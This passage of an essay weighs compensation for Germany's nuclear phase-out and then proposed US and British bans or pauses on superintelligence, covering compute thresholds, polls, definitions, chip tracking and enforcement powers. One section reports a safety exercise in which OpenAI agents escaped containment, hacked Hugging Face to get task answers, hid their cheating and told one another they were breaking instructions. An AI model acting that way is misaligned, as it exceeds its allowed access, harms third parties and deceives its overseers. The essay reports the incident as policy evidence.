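Germany owed the nuclear companies compensation because parliament had told them they could rely on certain rules, and they had spent money or given up claims as a result. The majority could still change its mind about the danger, but it could not make the companies bear the whole cost of having relied on parliament. This basis for compensation is narrower than a general duty to pay companies to stop endangering people, which Nozick rejected. It would not apply if the invented town refused the plant at the outset, because the company would lose only what it had hoped to gain.

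Compensation for everything would create a different problem. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on an upgrade that will earn $150 million if its plant stays open and nothing if the plant closes, and there is an even chance of closure. On average the upgrade earns $75 million, so it wastes $25 million. If the government refunds the cost whenever it closes a plant, the company expects

½ × $150 million + ½ × $100 million − $100 million = $25 million,

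and it goes ahead at the taxpayers' expense. The court's cut-off in March 2011 prevents this, because companies can't claim for money they spend after a clear warning. A legislature that is considering a restriction should therefore say so early.

The court held that compensation can save a law only if the public interest justifies the restriction. An owner who thinks a ban is unjustified must challenge it, and may not accept the ban and then demand compensation. This rule also protects the public, because it stops a wealthy majority from paying owners instead of justifying its restrictions.

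Where exceptions or transition periods could make a restriction fair, the court preferred them to payments. But with a dangerous technology, a transition prolongs the danger. Each year the town's plant keeps running is expected to cause ten more deaths, so if the town owes the company something, it should usually close the plant right away and pay. A transition makes more sense when money can't solve the problem quickly, for instance if the hospital needs a year to find another source of power.

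Equal treatment would have saved Germany most of the €2.4 billion. It also keeps a majority from punishing an unpopular company, or a foreign one whose owners have no vote, by closing it first. If the town bans reactors above a certain level of risk, it should apply the same limit to any reactor it owns.

The duty of review in *Kalkar* concerned a permission that might prove too generous. The same reasoning should apply to a ban, because a ban goes on burdening people after the reason for it has gone. Germany reconsidered its closing dates in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut its gas supply, and let the last three reactors run until April 2023. Legislators are more likely to review a law if it sets a date for the review, though the Swiss moratorium shows that a date alone is not enough.

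### What depends on the German constitution

The German court could count the state's constitutional duty to protect life in parliament's favor. The United States Constitution mostly limits what government may do to people and does not generally oblige it to protect them from private dangers. American judges also do not usually apply a four-step test to economic regulation. Under the deferential standard that follows *Jacobson*, an American legislature could probably ban reactors more easily than a German one.

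A U.S. government that closed nuclear plants might have to pay their owners more than Germany did. Since 1922 the U.S. Supreme Court has treated a regulation that goes too far as a taking of property, even if the government acquires nothing. An owner who proves a taking is entitled to market value, and one who doesn't gets nothing, so U.S. law has no equivalent of Germany's "adequate" payment. In 1992 the court held that the government owes nothing, even for a rule that makes land worthless, if existing property or nuisance law already forbade the use. It gave the example of an owner who must remove a nuclear plant because it turns out to sit on an earthquake fault. That exception depends on the danger of the particular site, so it would be harder to apply to a government that closed every reactor because the public had become less willing to accept a known risk.

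The details of the rule that only the legislature may make the basic choice are also specific to German law. The rule limits ministries and regulators, and it does not imply that a parliament has a better claim to decide than the voters, who made the choice in Austria. American courts have recently moved in a similar direction by requiring clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political importance.

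In Britain, judges can't strike down an act of Parliament. They can declare that it violates the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property, but Parliament decides whether to change the act. A company whose reactor was closed would depend on the majority that closed it for any compensation owed. Foreign companies may be able to bring a claim under a treaty, as Vattenfall did, but RWE and E.ON could not use that treaty against their own government. A country that wants to treat domestic and foreign owners alike therefore has to write the protection into its own law.

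## What the arguments imply for banning or pausing advanced AI

In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Neither is likely to pass soon, but both are specific enough to show what a majority would be deciding, whom it would restrict and how it could later reverse the decision.

### The American and British bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the act would permanently ban AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

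The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more computing operations. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach that total in

10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice this threshold's number of operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the pause would cover practically every new frontier model. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

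Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

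The draft also restricts three kinds of precursor:

- Resources, starting with computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their chips, how much they use and, where known, for what purpose.
- Skills, such as hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and developing weapons, when an AI system can do these things without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
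- Accelerants, meaning research goals that would bring superintelligence closer. The draft names one, the automation of AI research, and makes it a crime to pursue it.

It would be an offence to try to develop superintelligence or to recklessly disregard the risk of doing so, and hoping to produce benefits would be no defence. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Deliberately automating AI research would carry the same penalties. These provisions would have practical effect in Britain because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

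Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, because they lack parliamentary time and government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government called it the wrong approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The American bill is also unlikely to pass, because Republicans control Congress.

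### A prohibition with two conditions

The Superintelligence Statement, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed it.

The Statement gives a ban a purpose that later voters can check, but it does not define the "broad consensus" among scientists or the "strong buy-in" from the public that it requires before the ban is lifted. If broad consensus means 90 per cent of scientists, 11 per cent could keep the ban in place indefinitely. If strong buy-in means two-thirds of the public, the rule favours keeping the ban and so fails May's neutrality condition. Its supporters would then have to argue that building too early is a worse mistake than building too late.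 The Statement also does not say which country's public must agree.

### Reporting laws and data-centre votes

American states have passed much milder laws. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to have safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois had become the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

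These laws help a legislature learn what companies are doing, and they cost companies far less than a ban would. But a company can publish its framework, report an accident on time, pass an audit of whether it followed its own rules, and still build a system that nobody can control. The laws therefore do not prevent what a ban is meant to prevent, though they could supply the evidence for a ban.

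Local voters have gone further than the states, but mostly for other reasons. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 measures restricting data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The news outlet Capital B reported that opponents mainly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Neighbours can legitimately restrict a building on those grounds, but it would be wrong to count their votes as votes against superintelligence, since many of them might welcome a data centre somewhere else.

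Sanders linked the two issues himself in a bill he introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop data centre construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI.

### How strong the evidence of danger is

The best evidence that companies can lose control of their systems is a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to the task OpenAI had set them. Walker's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating instructions. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach and that Anthropic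 and Meta have also admitted to escapes.

This incident resembles a near miss at a reactor. It shows one way a more capable system could do great damage, and it refutes the objection that AI escaping human control is pure conjecture. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody died, so the incident does not by itself establish a risk of human extinction. The press release also cites AI-designed viruses as evidence that AI could help make biological weapons. The first such viruses, which researchers in California announced in 2025, infect only bacteria, so they are weaker evidence than the release suggests.

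On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, staff had found the models hard to contain or control. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Anonymous accounts are hard to check, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who publicly support the Sanders–Casar bill.

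Walker notes that some critics regard talk of an AI apocalypse as another form of industry hype. That might explain why a chief executive warns investors about a product's enormous power, but it does not explain well why engineers would support a law that could end their own jobs.

Estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. More recently,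 an Anthropic employee put the chance that superintelligence would wipe out humanity at over 10 per cent, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*.

None of these figures comes from accident records, and the people who gave them have often read the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams of engineers. Still, a legislator who rejects the estimates needs to be very confident that they are wrong. If she thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the risk is 10 per cent, and that it is otherwise zero, her average estimate is 2 per cent, or 160 million expected deaths among people now alive.

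Legislators have less time to study the danger if superintelligence will arrive soon, and forecasts differ. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. In a debate that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. If a country plans for 2040 and the AI arrives in 2027, it may have no law when it needs one. If it restricts AI too early, it will lose years of benefits, though it could recover some of them by repealing the law.

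This evidence would probably meet the standard in *Pfizer*, since it includes documented incidents, a plausible mechanism and the judgement of people who know the systems, but it would probably not satisfy a court that required proof that a ban was "demonstrably necessary".

### What people told pollsters

The most frequently cited poll appeared with the Statement and is quoted beneath plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*. It found that only 5 per cent of American adults supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", while 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, or should never build it.

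In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the 64 per cent as agreement with the Statement. But the figure combines people who want a conditional ban with people who want a permanent one, so it cannot show whether the public prefers the Statement or the Sanders–Casar bill. The poll also described the status quo in loaded terms, because few people would say they favour anything "fast" and "unregulated".

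In another poll, conducted by YouGov for ControlAI in January 2025, 60 per cent of British adults supported outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. A person could support such rules and still oppose a ban.

The polls give legislators a good reason to hold hearings and a vote, but they do not in themselves authorise anything, because respondents had heard no evidence and had not considered what they would give up. Under Christiansen and Hallsson's test, legislators should count the opinions people would hold after correcting their factual mistakes, and polls of this kind do not measure those opinions.

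### Lost benefits

Opponents of a ban say it would deprive people of cures and cheaper goods. Casar himself expects AI to bring "medical breakthroughs", but he says the bill would not pause all AI. The Statement's organisers likewise distinguish superintelligence from useful tools, which they think could bring what the Future of Life Institute calls a "pro-human AI renaissance". This distinction works for a program that reads X-rays but not for general models above the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be medical researchers' best tools.

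A rough calculation shows how the cost of delay to patients compares with the danger. If a controllable superintelligence would prevent half of the world's 62 million yearly deaths, a year's delay costs 31 million lives. To save as many as it costs, the delay has to lower the chance of killing all eight billion people by

31 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

If researchers could halve a 5 per cent risk in one year, waiting would be well worth it. But if the risk had fallen to 0.3 per cent, another year could not save enough lives to justify the wait, even if it eliminated the risk. Counting future generations would justify waiting longer. The calculation supports a pause that ends when safety research no longer reduces the risk enough to warrant more delay, and it counts against a permanent ban. Congress can repeal a permanent ban, but the bill's opponents would need a majority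 to do so.

### Rivals abroad

President Trump gave the usual argument against acting alone when he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The British government made a related argument when it rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous AI, saying that blocking a system in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or developers built it elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that a national AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

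The effect of a national ban depends on how many of the dangerous projects are in that country. If five developers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If Britain stopped one of them, the total would fall only to 7.8 per cent. If the United States stopped four, it would fall to 2 per cent, unless the remaining developer became more reckless or the four moved abroad. Germany's constitutional court upheld the nuclear phase-out even though reactors kept running across the border, but closing a German reactor reliably removed a danger to the people living near it. A British AI ban would not give Britons the same local protection, because a system built abroad could still harm them.

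Trump's argument also assumes that the winner could control what it built. Sobel denies this in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, writing that a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as the rest of the world. If he is right, a government gains nothing by building one first, though a government that expects to keep control still has a strong reason to race.

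Both bills therefore direct their governments to seek an international agreement, though Sobel admits that his may not deliver one. Some of the companies say they would welcome such an agreement. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A domestic ban could help negotiations by showing that a government is serious, but it could also give away something the government might have traded for a rival's promise. Landemore and Tang's proposed witness would be useful only once there was a promise to check.

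Reynolds's warning applies better to a broad licensing law than to Sobel's bill. Under ControlAI's draft, a company commits no offence by work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, so an American company could train an ordinary model at home and sell it in Britain without taking the precautions the bill requires for training.

### Definitions that a court could apply

A criminal law has to make clear what it prohibits. Sanders and Casar's first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* described a ban on AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. They published it on 3 September, the day OpenAI released a model that its president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Under that wording, the model could have been illegal to sell from the day it was released. The bill introduced three weeks later bans only systems that exceed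 human performance, which is an improvement, but it is still unclear whether "human" means an average person or the best expert in each field.

The ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" creates more trouble because, read literally, it would cover much of the AI that Casar says the bill would leave alone. Roll Call lists the ability to deceive humans among those characteristics, and today's chatbots already have it.

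ControlAI's definition avoids comparing AI with human intelligence, but it may also be too broad. A hacking program that could shut down every police computer in the country might "render ineffective" the police without being good at anything else. A government would have good reason to ban such a program, but not to classify it as superintelligence.

Both definitions also depend on abilities that a company can test only after it has trained the system. In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer raised the precedent of the 14-day rule for embryo research. Mary Warnock's committee on fertility treatment recommended in the 1980s that scientists should not experiment on human embryos more than 14 days old, at a time when nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in a laboratory. The rule shows that a legislature can set a limit before the technology exists. But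 an embryo's age is easy to measure, and nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI system is to disempowering humanity.

A limit on training computation is the nearest equivalent. It is clear in advance and an inspector can check it, but it also stops harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones. Legislators could combine the two approaches by tying prison sentences to clear computing limits and to named tests that a system must not pass. The broad definition of superintelligence would then serve only to guide the regulator that updates those limits and tests.

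### The power a ban would give the state

Enforcing a ban requires inspectors, records and the right to shut projects down. Under ControlAI's draft, inspectors could enter business premises, operate a company's systems and bar the company from watching the tests. The home secretary could order a company to suspend an activity on reasonable belief that it was likely to break the law, and the draft sets no maximum length for the suspension. Emergency directions are better limited, because they last at most six months and the home secretary must give Parliament reasons for renewing one.

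On 1 and 2 September, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating bodies specifically for AI, according to Forkast. But governments that reject a ban may still take new powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the British government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

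In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies their book on superintelligence, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have used it against chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so they say inspectors would visit data centres and leave ordinary people alone. Their proposed treaty would also forbid governments to build superintelligence. They agree that the bar for state intervention should be high, but think superintelligence meets it.

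This is a good answer to the fear of a surveillance state like Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", because watching a few hundred buildings is very different from watching eight billion people. The British draft takes the same approach by applying its prohibitions to the Crown, so ministers could not build what they forbid companies to build. But the answer holds only while training needs so many chips, as Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledge. They suggest that in ten years a laptop might be enough for serious AI development if nobody stops chips and algorithms from improving.

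### How governments could lose the ability to act

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a researcher at the same institute, examines that deadline in detail. He asks whether governments that do not want to restrict AI today will still be able to do so if they change their minds. He assumes that they would ban training runs above a computing threshold, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance.

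He identifies 15 ways this could become harder or impossible. He classes four as reversible, such as states refusing inspections, and six as difficult to reverse, such as losing track of where chips are. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and the discovery of more efficient training methods, because nobody can make people forget a discovery.

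Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. If a model now takes 10,000 chips and 29 days to train, the number of chips needed for an equally capable model in the same time would fall like this:

| Years from now | Falling 3-fold a year | Falling 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 167 |
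| 2 | 1,111 | 3 |
| 3 | 370 | Less than 1 |

Inspectors could still find the project after three years at the slow rate, but at the fast rate they would have to search people's homes. Progress might not continue at sixtyfold for three years, but a government that waits does not know which rate applies.

Training is also much easier to restrict than use. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model, but someone with only a few can run it. The largest publicly available models take up about one terabyte, so a person with a one-gigabit connection could copy one in a little over two hours. A company could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove that no copy remained. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent the training of such models. A law that required approval only before public release would not do that, and it would not cover the internal models that,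 according to Axios, worried employees.

His argument extends Collingridge's dilemma. Regulators eventually cleaned up the exhaust of cars already on the road, but they could not recall an AI model once thousands of people had copied it. His argument is also a reply to the claim that a legislature gives up nothing by waiting, since inaction may decide the matter for every later legislature.

The arguments most directly imply that governments should track chips now, which is a weaker measure than a ban. Barnett presents his recommendations as cheap ways to preserve a choice. A record of who has large numbers of chips restricts almost nobody, and it closely resembles the register Mill proposed for poisons.

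Barnett's full plan is harder to reconcile with the reassurance that Soares and Yudkowsky offer. He thinks governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research to stop algorithms from improving. They could enforce this by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. That would affect far fewer people than general surveillance, but it would restrict inquiry, and a ban on publishing results would run into legal protections for ideas and code as speech. Supporters of a long ban should openly defend these restrictions on research, because a ban on large training runs alone may not last.

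### Comparing the proposals

The table compares the proposals and laws on six points that mattered in the disputes over reactors and crops.

| | Sanders–Casar bill | British bill | Statement | State AI laws | Data-centre votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Incidents and expert warnings | The same, plus a published case for each set of precautions | Expert warnings | Enough for a duty to report | Local costs, not AI risk |
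| Precision | Clear pause, vague ban | Clear registers, vague main offence | Conditions undefined | Mostly clear | Mostly clear |
| Necessity | Strong for a pause, weaker for a permanent ban | Limited while others build abroad | Depends on the conditions | Mild, but cannot stop a project | Depends on the local harm |
| Who decided | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Signatories | Elected legislatures | Local voters |
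| Burden | Halted projects, prison | Halted projects, up to life in prison | Halted projects | Paperwork and audits | Lost building sites |
| Review | Pause has an end, ban does not | Precautions every six months, ban has no expiry | Two conditions for lifting | Ordinary amendment | Varies |

The pause is the best part of the American bill. It has a clear threshold, and it lasts while a regulator learns what it needs to know. But it ends only when the department is "fully staffed", so a president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and one who disliked it could end it by filling them quickly, then issue weak rules. Congress should set a date on which the pause lapses unless both houses vote to renew it, because a choice this important belongs to the legislature, as Germany's constitutional court said about nuclear power.

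The British draft provides better for review. The home secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces the danger and why it restricts no more than necessary, then review that justification at least every six months. But this duty covers only the precautions, and Parliament would never have to reconsider the ban on superintelligence. A yearly report on whether scientists had learned to control such systems, followed by a vote, would fill this gap.

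The companies have some claim to fair treatment, since they invested in chips and buildings while the law allowed it and the American government encouraged it. That claim is weaker now that companies have promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fail to keep up with their systems, as Sanders's office quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as doing. A law that enforced those promises could hardly surprise them, although each company had expected to decide for itself when to act. Companies could also still use most of their chips to run existing models. Compensating them for money they spent before a clear warning would follow the German example, but taxpayers should not pay for a data centre that a company starts after Congress has begun to debate a pause.

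### Where the four views part over AI

People who hold any of the four views can support chip registers, incident reports and outside audits. Supporters of majority rule want voters to have the information, and defenders of a right against risk want to know who is endangering whom. Mill would accept these requirements because they barely hinder legitimate users. Someone who puts survival first would see them as the minimum needed to act later. Even Thierer, who doubts that bans on AI would work, allows binding law against true existential threats.

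Defenders of liberty disagree even about a temporary pause. Feinberg would allow one because the possible harm is so grave. A follower of Thierer would want stronger evidence that the harm is coming, and would expect a temporary agency to become a permanent obstacle. The other three views support a pause on the present evidence, though the democratic view does so only if a majority votes for it.

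These arguments give limited support to a permanent ban on advanced AI. Bostrom would oppose one because he regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. A rights theorist has no objection to a superintelligence that endangers nobody. Defenders of majority rule would accept a permanent ban as binding, provided that a later majority could repeal it.

The sharpest conflict would come if voters chose to go ahead. Suppose Congress held long hearings, accepted that superintelligence had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and voted to permit it for the cures it might bring. Waldron could tell an American who had opposed it that her vote had counted equally, but he could not say this to a farmer in Kenya, who had no vote. Hansson would ask what the farmer gets in return for the danger, and Soares would ask who had paid for the apocalypse insurance. If survival comes first, officials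 would have a reason to defy the vote, but nobody who holds that view has shown how to give them that power without also giving it to officials who are wrong.
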